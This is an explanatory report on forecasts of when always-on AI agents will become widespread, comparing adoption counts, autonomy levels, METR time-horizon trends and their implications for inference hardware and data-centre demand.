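# When autonomous AI agents will become widespread, and what the timing means for hardware demand

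## What is an always-on agent, and what would count as widespread?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, instead of answering once. An always-on agent keeps running in the background and acts when something needs doing, without waiting to be asked each time. Banks, research groups and AI companies expect such agents to be widely used by about 2030, though their dates differ. Plans worth trillions of dollars for chips, data centres and power plants depend partly on those dates. A lot of expensive equipment may stand idle if the agents come late, and there will be a shortage if they come early.

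Several always-on agents became available in autumn 2026. Meta launched one on 8 September, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents it as a personal agent that offers help and ideas unprompted. OpenAI followed on 29 September with "dots", which run continuously on their own cloud computers, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). Anthropic released a trial version of a rival agent, Claude Duet, on 21 October, according to its *Release notes* (2026).

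The word "agent" has a looser meaning than these launches suggest. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed the research and found no standard definition. Even leading companies differ, with OpenAI emphasizing independence from the user and Anthropic emphasizing a language model's choice of its own steps and tools. Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents to Boost Productivity and Size of Software Market* (July 2025) described an industry settling on autonomy as the central feature, but most of the examples its analysts had seen in the previous six months were chatbots with basic integrations. Any count of "agents" from that period therefore probably includes many chatbots.

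### Sorting an inbox

Suppose someone has forty unread emails. To answer one with a chatbot, they have to open the message, paste it into the chat window, ask for a reply, and copy the answer back. The chatbot receives only that email, not the other thirty-nine, and stops after one reply.

An agent started by a person gets the whole job in one instruction, such as "go through this morning's mail and draft any replies that are due." It works through the messages one by one and stops after the last. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, the user can interrupt a running job with new information, pause it, ask for a progress summary, or end it early and keep the partial results. In *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, a Sequoia Capital interview with the team behind that product, Isa Fulford of OpenAI said that users still started every agent task, and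 that agents should eventually do things without being asked.

A background agent needs to be instructed only once. The simplest kind runs on a schedule. Tom's Guide's *I built a Claude agent to manage my inbox* explains how to have Claude scan Gmail every hour, review new messages, draft replies and add invitations to the calendar. The job runs in the cloud, so the laptop can be off. Other background agents react to events. In TechRadar's *I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went*, the writer set ChatGPT to run whenever an email arrived, but to send an alert only if the message required action or came from family. After closing the inbox, the writer received three alerts.

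With Claude Duet, the user does not even have to set up a trigger. It monitors the user's connected apps through the day, sends a briefing each morning and flags items it classifies as needing attention, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*.

"Always-on" is a slightly misleading name, at least for agents that start work on a schedule or a trigger. The agent is always available, but its language model runs only when one of these starts it. An hourly schedule means 24 runs a day, and a five-minute schedule, which Tom's Guide suggests for some users, means 288. TechRadar's trigger starts a run for every email, including spam, even though the user saw only three alerts. Unlike a chatbot, a background agent can keep creating work for the data centre while its user sleeps, because the schedule or the incoming mail determines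 when it runs.

### Levels of autonomy

Discussions of "autonomous agents" tend to conflate how long an agent runs with how much it may do without permission. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without user involvement, and divides it into five levels by the user's role. The paper illustrates the levels with a research report on the economic effects of generative AI. Here they are applied to the inbox.

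| Level | The user's role | What happens to the inbox |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user reads and answers the mail; the agent summarises or suggests wording on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent split the pile, and the user can take over any draft |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent works through the pile and asks about preferences, such as which clients come first |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does everything and stops only when it gets stuck or reaches a consequential step, such as sending |
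| 5 | Observer | The agent reads, answers and files alone; the user can read the log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues hold the model and its tools constant from level 1 to level 5, because their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision. Developers can keep a very capable agent at level 2 if they want the user involved, and even a weak agent can operate at level 5 if the job is simple enough. They propose measuring an agent's level by the least help it needs to reach a chosen success rate on a set of tasks. The agent first works with no help. If it falls short, a standby user approves or rejects its steps, then answers its questions, and so on, until it reaches that rate.

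*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels to sort agents by risk. It traces the idea to an older ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work and compares it with the levels that regulators and carmakers use for self-driving cars.

On this scale, the agents of autumn 2026 are mostly at level 4 for important actions. Claude Duet asks before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes anything, and it will not trade securities even with permission. Users of dots set rules for which actions the agent may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take. So an agent can run day and night and still need a person several times a day. A forecast of "autonomous agents by 2030" might mean level 4 agents, which are already on sale, or make the much bolder prediction of level 5 agents.

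The research firm Gartner has its own five-level scale, from basic chatbots at level 1 to full autonomy at level 5. Its analyst Hardeep Singh said in ITPro's *Agentic AI is spurring a ‘fundamental shift’ in cloud infrastructure consumption* that most businesses were still experimenting at levels 1 to 3. Feng and colleagues do not count a plain chatbot as an agent, so the lowest levels of the two scales do not match.

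How widespread agents appear to be depends heavily on the choice of level. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business software in May and June 2025, all at organisations with at least 250 full-time employees. Three quarters said they were piloting or deploying some form of AI agent, or had already deployed one, but only 15% were even considering agents that need no human oversight.

### Five ways to count

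"Widespread" is no better defined than "agent". It can refer to at least five quantities:

- the share of workers who use agents
- the share of companies with agents in production, meaning in real operation and not on trial
- the number of agents running
- agents' share of all the tokens that AI models process (a token is a short word or part of one, the unit in which models read and write)
- the share of work that agents do unattended

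These measures can reach the same threshold years apart. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 employees who each work 40 hours a week, 600 start an agent once a week, and each run lasts half an hour and saves half an hour of work. By the first measure agents are widespread, because 60% of workers use them. By the second, the company counts fully as an adopter. But the agents do only 300 hours of work a week, less than 1% of the staff's 40,000, and on average fewer than two are running at any moment. These figures don't determine the agents' share of the company's tokens, but it might well be large, because an agent uses more tokens than a chatbot.

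If the same 600 people each had an always-on agent, the number of agents running would rise from two to 600. The share of workers would not change, and the share of work done unattended might hardly change either.

Gartner's best-known agent forecast uses another measure, the share of business applications that include task-specific agents. Gartner (2025) predicted that this share would reach 40% by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in August 2025. The forecast covers what software companies ship, and a product can include an agent that no customer ever switches on.

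Even for a single product, the number of users depends on what is counted. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in October 2026 that more than 10 million people had started using Muse, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reported that about a quarter of users engaged with it on a given day, which would be about 2.5 million. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, drawing on internal data from the weeks after launch, reported that over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and over 4 million used it in some way. The extra million may be people who only read what the agent sent them. Because Muse's selling point is that it does not need prompts, counting them is an odd way to measure its use.

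The total number of tokens that agents process matters most for hardware demand, more than their share of all tokens. A million agents that each check one mailbox an hour and a thousand agents that write software all night could need similar amounts of equipment.

### Tokens, chips and gigawatts

AI companies bill business customers by the token. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Unveils Always-On 'Dots' Agents, Cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol Model At DevDay 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model behind dots, costs $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, and that GPT-6.1 Sol costs a fifth of that. If an email is 500 tokens long, having Astra read forty of them once costs 20 cents.

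AI hardware is used for training, the long computation that produces a model, and for inference, which is running the finished model to do work. Agents add to inference. Gartner projects, according to ITPro, that companies will spend $23.3 billion in 2026 on AI-optimised cloud infrastructure for inference, compared with about $19 billion for training. That would make 2026 the first year in which spending on inference exceeds spending on training.

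Both jobs run on accelerators, chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), the best known, and Google's TPUs. An accelerator needs very fast memory beside it, usually high-bandwidth memory, and for agents this memory is often the tightest limit. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) attributes this to how models generate text. A model consists of billions of numbers called weights. When the model reads a prompt, the chip processes all the tokens at once and reuses each weight many times, so arithmetic speed limits how fast it can read. When the model writes, it produces one token at a time, and the chip must fetch all the weights from memory again for each token.

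Their example is a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, or 70 gigabytes, running on an Nvidia H100, whose memory delivers 3,350 gigabytes a second. Fetching the weights for each token takes about 21 milliseconds, so the chip cannot generate more than 48 tokens a second for one user, however fast it does arithmetic. A chatbot service answers hundreds of people with each pass through the weights, which raises total output but doesn't speed up any one agent, because an agent has to finish each step before it can begin the next.

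Agents also use a lot of memory. During a task, the model stores data about every token it has read or written in a key-value cache, which takes roughly 160 kilobytes per token for a model of this size. After 128,000 tokens, the cache takes up about 20 gigabytes. The weights take another 70, so a single long task needs about 90 gigabytes, more than the 80 available on an H100.

The rest of an agent's work happens on CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in any computer. Ordinary software opens web pages, searches mailboxes, runs code and passes the results back to the model. When OpenAI and Anthropic give each agent its own cloud computer, they add demand for CPUs and ordinary memory on top of the demand for accelerators.

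Builders measure the size of a data centre by the electrical power it can draw, because the chips inside change every few years and the power connection is much harder to change. A modern Nvidia rack, a cabinet holding 72 GPUs, draws 120 to 140 kilowatts, according to figures Ali and colleagues collected. One gigawatt, or a million kilowatts, could therefore run 7,100 to 8,300 of these racks, with more than half a million GPUs, if all the power went to them. The true number is lower because cooling and other equipment also use power. For scale, the chip company Cerebras has agreed to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts, three quarters of a gigawatt, for inference alone.

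### Why the date matters

A data centre takes one to two years to build and a chip factory about three, so companies have to order capacity before they can see the demand for it. If they wait for proof that agents are widespread, the hardware will arrive years later. The delays add up when the chips have to come from a new factory. Chips for a data centre that opens at the start of 2030 have to leave the factory in 2029, so construction of the factory has to start in 2026.

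Meta's Muse has about 10 million users, and the company is building capacity to serve more than a billion over the next few years, according to Asianet Newsable. Zuckerberg wants to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If most of that gain comes from using less computing per user, a hundredfold rise in users would require about ten times today's computing. A second tenfold gain would bring the requirement back to roughly today's level. How much computing Meta needs in a given year therefore depends on whether the new users or the efficiency gains come first. Gene Munster, an investor at Deepwater Asset Management, suggested that Muse could reach a billion users in less than two years, in which case Meta would need to have much of the construction under way already.

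## When do forecasters expect agents to be widespread?

Forecasts of when agents will be widespread range from 2027 to the late 2030s. Much of the difference arises because forecasters are answering different questions. Some predict what AI systems will be able to do, while others predict how many agents will be running or how many companies and workers will use them. Their methods also differ: some extend a trend in capability, some fit a growth curve to a survey or estimate of current use, and some ask a panel of experts.

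### Extrapolating capability

The best-known early date comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI agents come close to automating all programming in early 2027. They then speed up AI research, and within about a year AI is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained the choice of year in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). When the writing began, 2027 was lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast, meaning he thought an earlier and a later date equally likely. His median had moved later by publication, but the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

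The scenario is a poor guide to how many people will use agents, because its main agents work inside one AI company. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, projects that by the end of 2027 this company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking at 50 times human speed, with 6% of its computing power.

Since then the AI Futures Project has mostly tracked an earlier milestone, the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding agents had improved faster than they expected, but Kokotajlo had also relaxed his criterion. He now thought an AI would qualify once it could complete year-long tasks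 80% of the time, where he had previously required three-year tasks. Lifland's median for a slightly harder milestone was 2030 when *AI 2027* came out, so his forecast moved about two years later and has now returned to roughly where it started.

In a later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier and estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. A third member of the team gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

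The team's simplest model has three inputs, all concerning "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028, counting from mid-2026.

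Raising the target from 20 to 32, the median in the team's full model, delays the date by less than four months. Today's uplift has a much larger effect, the largest of any input, and measurements of it differ widely. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 in an April 2026 survey, which would bring the date forward to summer 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, from a study by the AI evaluation group METR, would push the date back to early 2030. METR believes its study understated the effect because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

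The team also extrapolated company revenue and the length of tasks that AI can complete, and got similar dates. This made Kokotajlo slightly more confident, but it is weak evidence because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and concede that they may have leaned towards their existing views. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the original *AI 2027* timeline, recalled predicting that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures forecasters thought (FutureSearch, 2025).

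### Fitting a growth curve

Market researchers mostly forecast adoption. IDC's *Agent Adoption* (2025) projects more than a billion active agents worldwide by 2029, forty times as many as in 2025. WAM's *China's active AI agents projected to reach 197 million by 2030* (2026) reports a newer forecast by IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur, which rises from 79.4 million in 2026 to 2.2 billion in 2030. The two forecasts are consistent, since the newer one implies growth of about 130% a year, which would put the total at roughly a billion in 2029.

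IDC's count includes agents inside ordinary business applications, stand-alone agents, and agents that companies build for themselves. IDC expects agents that people assemble with little or no programming to be the most numerous type by 2030. An employee who sets up five of these adds five to the total, regardless of how much work they do.

The forecast's token count also looks too low. *Preparing for the Agent Economy* (Perilli, 2026) puts the billion agents' daily workload at 217 billion actions and 3.7 trillion tokens. That is 217 actions per agent, or about one every seven minutes, which is plausible for an always-on agent. But it is only about 17 tokens per action, too few to read even a short email. IDC's own article labels the unit "tokens/calls", so the figure may mix tokens with requests to a model, and it would be risky to size a data centre from it.

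Gartner's numbers are higher. It predicts that people, companies and governments will have created more than 10 billion autonomous agents by the end of 2030 (IT-Online, *These are Gartner's top strategic predictions*, 2026). It also expects the average Fortune 500 company to go from fewer than 15 agents in 2025 to more than 150,000 in 2028 (Exame, *Gartner prevê explosão de agentes de IA nas empresas*, 2026). That forecast draws on several surveys and usage data (InfoCom, *Η Gartner βλέπει εκρηκτική αύξηση των AI agents στις επιχειρήσεις*, 2026). Gartner analyst Max Goss does not expect full autonomy within two years, because companies will keep people involved for security and governance. Most of the 150,000 would therefore be at level 4 or below on the five-level scale of autonomy.

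IDC also expects 60% of the world's 2,000 largest companies to run most of their business processes "AI-first" by 2029, leaving operations and decisions to agents, according to IT-Online's *AI-first business processes will dominate by 2029* (2026). The worldwide share in 2026 is 13%, according to IT-Online's *The five layers AI-first is rewriting* (2026). The share is much higher if it includes every company that has deployed agents. In IDC's survey, 95.4% of enterprises had done so by July 2026, in an average of 11 workflows.

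New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. The standard version is the logistic curve, on which the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same factor every year. IDC's forecast requires that ratio to slightly more than double each year, which would make half of companies AI-first about two and a half years after the 2026 figure. If the true starting share were 7%, they would reach that point less than a year later than that. If the curve were half as steep, it would take them five years, until about 2031. A single survey of current use can measure the starting share but not the steepness, which affects the date more.

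*When Intelligence Overloads Infrastructure* (Refai-Ahmed, Tatipamula and colleagues, 2025) gives by far the largest agent counts, projecting 50–100 billion agents in 2026 and 2–5 trillion in 2036, a rise of up to a hundredfold. Its authors include employees of the chip company AMD and the network equipment maker Ericsson. The lower 2026 figure is about 630 times IDC's because the paper's definition of an agent covers chatbots, small software services and AI embedded in devices.

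Their main model multiplies the number of internet-connected devices by the number of agents per device:

- Devices start at 25 billion in 2026 and grow 5% a year, reaching about 41 billion in 2036.
- Agents per device rise from 2 to 100, following the formula 2 × 50^(t/10), where t is the number of years after 2026.

Refai-Ahmed and colleagues estimate 50 billion agents in 2026 and about 4.1 trillion in 2036, an 81-fold increase. Most of this comes from their assumption that the number of agents per device will rise 50-fold, since the number of devices grows only 1.6-fold. If each device had 20 agents in 2036, the total would be 0.8 trillion. They tested the model by changing growth rates by 1%, which altered the results by up to 30%. They took this as confirmation that the model was robust, but 1% is a very small change to an assumption of 50-fold growth.

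They also tried two curves that level off at an assumed ceiling of 5 trillion agents. The logistic curve gives about 1.8 trillion in 2036. The other, a Gompertz curve, rises slowly at first, then faster, and flattens gradually. Their printed formula for it gives practically zero agents in 2026, so it cannot start from the same 50 billion as the others. Their model is useful for seeing what a given number of agents per device would imply, but it contains almost no evidence about when devices will have that many.

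### Asking experts

Expert forecasts are lower. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) surveyed 339 experts from industry, academia and policy for the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert expected AI to assist with 8% of US work hours in 2027 and 18% by 2030, up from 4% in 2025. A small play-money market on the same question, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, has a median between 20% and 25%.

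The question covers all generative AI, so an hour spent with a chatbot counts. It measures people's working hours, so an agent that works while its user sleeps may add nothing. The 18% figure is therefore compatible with either very few agents or very many.

Twelve forecasters on the forecasting platform Metaculus estimated that 71.4% of workers will report using AI daily in 2029 (*What percentage of workers will report that they use AI daily*). This estimate and the 18% figure could easily both be right. If 71% of workers used AI for two hours of an eight-hour day, it would assist with about 18% of work hours.

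The dates experts give depend more on the wording of the question than on anything else. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the same panel's answers to two questions about capability in spring 2026. One was when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, with 80% success. The experts' median answer was 2030. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, said 2028, and the public said 2037.

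The other question was about artificial general intelligence, and the experts' median answer was 2050. This meant an AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The 2050 date assumes that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such an AI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Allowing for the other 20% moves the date by which the odds reach 50% to roughly 2057. Someone could therefore cite either 2030 or 2057 from the same survey as the date experts expect.

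The Forecasting Research Institute's report originally presented 23% as the probability of a "rapid progress" scenario by 2030. The institute changed the wording after a critic objected in the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would pick that scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality.

### The slow view

Analysts at theCUBE Research expect agents to take "most of a decade" to mature and spread through companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI factories face a long payback period but trillions in upside* (2025). That suggests the early or middle 2030s, counting from late 2025. Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026) also forecasts slow adoption among knowledge workers, with 12% using agents in 2030 and 37% in 2040.

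Their argument is based on how companies change. Companies must test an agent that writes business software, connect it to older systems, test it again, document it, and approve it under their own rules. TheCUBE's analysts add that company data is often too messy for agents to use, and that suppliers had yet to offer trustworthy agent software that works without custom integration. They also cite the "productivity J-curve" described by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, in which companies adopting a general-purpose technology first spend heavily on training and redesigning their work, and gain little until later. Brynjolfsson said the boom from electricity took about 30 years to arrive.

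There is some evidence of this friction. Forrester's *Predictions 2026* expected companies to put off a quarter of their AI spending until 2027. Software Strategies Blog's *Roundup of agentic AI forecasts and market estimates, 2026* (2026) cites a McKinsey finding that 23% of organisations had scaled up their use of agents, and a Gartner forecast that 40% of agent projects face cancellation by 2027. IDC partly shares this view. In April 2026 it said most companies were at an early stage and the turning point would come closer to the end of the decade, according to IT-Online's *How to harness tech as AI reshapes the economy* (2026).

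Even researchers who extrapolate AI capabilities expect delays in some industries. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, forecasts that AI will have changed software engineering dramatically by 2030. But it also forecasts that few if any drugs approved by then will have benefited from the AI tools available when it was written, because laboratory work and clinical trials take years.

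The slow view is persuasive about company-wide change, but it applies much less to consumers, who don't need to redesign a business before using an agent. Meta's Muse, for example, attracted more than 10 million people within two months. The J-curve is also a weaker argument for late hardware demand than it first appears, because it describes a period in which companies invest heavily for little return, and tokens are part of that investment. Companies could use enormous amounts of computing for years before agents made them more productive, if they were willing to keep paying.

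### Comparing like with like

The table groups the main forecasts by what they measure.

| Measure | Forecaster and date | Prediction | Method | What the forecaster sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents running | IDC and Inspur, in WAM, September 2026 | 2.2 billion in 2030 | Adoption model | Market research; servers |
| Agents running | Gartner, in IT-Online, September 2026 | Over 10 billion by end of 2030 | Analysts' prediction | Research and advice |
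| Agents running | Gartner, in Exame, April 2026 | Over 150,000 per average Fortune 500 company in 2028 | Surveys and usage data | Research and advice |
| Agents running | Refai-Ahmed and colleagues, 2025 | 2–5 trillion in 2036 | Growth curves | Chips and network equipment (some authors' employers) |
| Share of companies | IDC (2025), October 2025 | 45% coordinate agents at scale by 2030 | Analysts' prediction | Market research |
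| Share of companies | IDC, in IT-Online, November 2026 | 60% of the largest run most processes AI-first by 2029 | Analysts' prediction | Market research |
| Share of workers | Metaculus, undated | 71% use any AI daily in 2029 | 12 forecasters | Forecasting services |
| Share of workers | Goldman Sachs, May 2026 | 12% of knowledge workers use agents in 2030 | Adoption forecast | Banking and investment services |
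| Share of work | Murphy and colleagues, November 2025 | AI assists with 18% of US work hours in 2030 | Expert panel | Nothing; nonprofit research |
| Share of work | Gartner, October 2024 | Agents make 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028 | Analysts' prediction | Research and advice |
| Capability only | AI Futures Project, *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Superhuman AI by about the end of 2027 | Scenario and extrapolation | Nothing; nonprofit research |
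| Capability only | AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 or mid-2030 | Extrapolation | Nothing; nonprofit research |
| Capability only | Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Eight-hour tasks by 2030 (experts) or 2028 (superforecasters) | Expert panel | Nothing; nonprofit research |

None of these forecasters predicts what share of all tokens agents will account for. The largest agent counts come from forecasters who sell research to technology companies or work for companies that sell hardware. Those commercial ties are a reason for caution, although broad definitions of "agent" explain much of the difference.

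Refai-Ahmed and colleagues' main model gives about 290 billion agents in 2030, 130 times IDC's figure of 2.2 billion, but it counts chatbots and embedded devices. Without those, the remaining gap is between IDC's figure and Gartner's 10 billion, which is about four and a half times as high. At IDC's growth rate, the number of agents would grow that much in less than two years. The two firms' forecasts for business applications are even closer. Gartner expected 40% to include agents by the end of 2026, and IDC expects agents to enhance more than 40% by 2027.

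Gartner's and IDC's forecasts of agent counts agree less than they appear to, because their 2025 estimates are very different. Gartner's figure of fewer than 15 agents per Fortune 500 company implies a total of fewer than 7,500 in 2025, while IDC's figures imply about 25 million worldwide. By 2028, the Fortune 500 would have 75 million of roughly 420 million agents, raising their share from 0.03% to 18%. Gartner probably counted only officially deployed agents in 2025, and its 2028 figure may include every small helper that an employee sets up.

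Forecasts about workers also conflict less than they seem to. Metaculus' 71% covers the use of any AI, while Goldman Sachs' 12% covers only the use of agents, which could explain most of the gap. If both are right, most people who use AI at work around 2030 will still be using something closer to a chatbot.

Forecasters disagree about capability even when they use the same measure. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the expert panel's median date for eight-hour tasks on METR's benchmark was 2030. When the survey opened, the best result at 80% success was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Kokotajlo assumed that task length doubled every four months. At that rate, it would pass eight hours by early 2027 even from the lower figure, about three years before the experts' median date.

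## Does the growth of AI capability support dates around 2030?

The growth of AI capability supports dates around 2030 for software tasks with a clear goal. At recent rates of progress, AI agents should be able to complete a month-long programming task about half the time by 2027 or 2028. If agents must be more reliable, or are judged on real work instead of test tasks, the date moves to between 2028 and 2032. There is less evidence for work whose quality can't be checked automatically.

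Most of these calculations depend on one chart, published by METR. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes it as an obsession among Wall Street investors as well as AI researchers, so misreading it could affect data centre spending.

### How METR measures an agent

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes with a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

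1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
2. The AI agent attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times. Most of the scoring is automatic, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
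3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The measured time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

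The time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can handle, not how long it can run alone. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. METR also counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Many always-on agents do hundreds of short, unrelated jobs, which don't require a long time horizon. An agent that sorts email, for example, can manage with a time horizon of a few minutes, as long as it almost never fails.

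### The best models have outgrown the test

METR's 80% result of 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 was for Claude Mythos Preview, which had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

The best models are difficult to measure because there are too few long tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, but only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had completion times measured on people, and the rest relied on estimates. A month later, METR (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could already do almost all of it. The estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

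In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months. The January revision gave a doubling time of 6.5 months since 2019, and 4.3 months for models released from 2023 onwards. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treating the human times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less stable, and would be 2.3 times too high or too low if METR's human times were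 all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another.

The faster rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, attributes the faster rate to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning quickly because they started from a low level. The essay predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the computing budget.

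AI capability growth has shown little sign of slowing so far. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

METR's investigation of Anthropic found a larger change, with the company's progress on the index about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Zvi finds this convincing in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but accepts that the public models alone could be read as one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on three internal models that outsiders cannot use. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's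 use of its own AI in research, but Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public report.

Doubling times of seven and four months are therefore reasonable slow and fast cases, although progress could turn out faster than the fast one.

### From a working day to a working month

If time horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the time needed to reach a target is

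T = d × log2(target ÷ current)

where d is the doubling time and the logarithm gives the number of doublings. A working day is 8 hours and a working month about 167, so going from one to the other means growing 21-fold, or about 4.4 doublings. That takes 31 months at seven months per doubling, and 18 months at four.

Mythos Preview could already handle tasks of two working days, or 16 hours. Reaching month-long tasks would require another 3.4 doublings, which would take 24 months in the slow case and 14 in the fast one. Counting from May 2026, agents would reach that length between summer 2027 and spring 2028. At 80% success, they would start from 3 hours 6 minutes and need 5.8 doublings, which moves the range to between spring 2028 and autumn 2029.

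Errors in the starting value have a small effect on the dates because the formula takes its logarithm. If METR's horizons were 2.3 times too high, the dates would be five to eight months later. METR (2026) estimated that noise in the human times might have inflated the best models' 50% horizons enough to justify cutting them by about 30%, which would delay the dates by two to four months.

A bigger problem for the extrapolation is that METR's tasks differ from real work. They are self-contained, with full instructions and a clear definition of success. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knows the project might finish much sooner. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, considers the tasks so contrived that the chart is almost no help in judging whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He quotes METR's own list of differences from real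 work, which includes automatic scoring and the absence of other agents to coordinate or compete with.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed its researchers' real work tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

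Fitting a curve like METR's to these pairs of figures gives a rough time horizon for real research work. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The October figure is well below the 16 hours on METR's tasks, but the growth rate is similar. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Each curve depends on only two points, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data, so they could easily be wrong. OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. If staff gave them harder tasks, the figures understate the progress.

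Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds the same pattern. His estimates imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, while benchmark-based estimates for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long. His figure of 26.7 hours for the best model in September 2026 makes the gap look even wider, but it comes from converting Epoch index scores into time horizons. That conversion probably exaggerates, because the figure would mean more than three doublings from Mythos Preview's 3 hours 6 minutes in less than five months.

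The table shows when agents would reach month-long tasks from each starting point.

| Tasks | Success rate | Latest time horizon | Doublings needed | Date if doubling every 7 months | Date if doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test tasks, May 2026 | 50% | 16 hours | 3.4 | Spring 2028 | Summer 2027 |
| METR's test tasks, May 2026 | 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes | 5.8 | Autumn 2029 | Spring 2028 |
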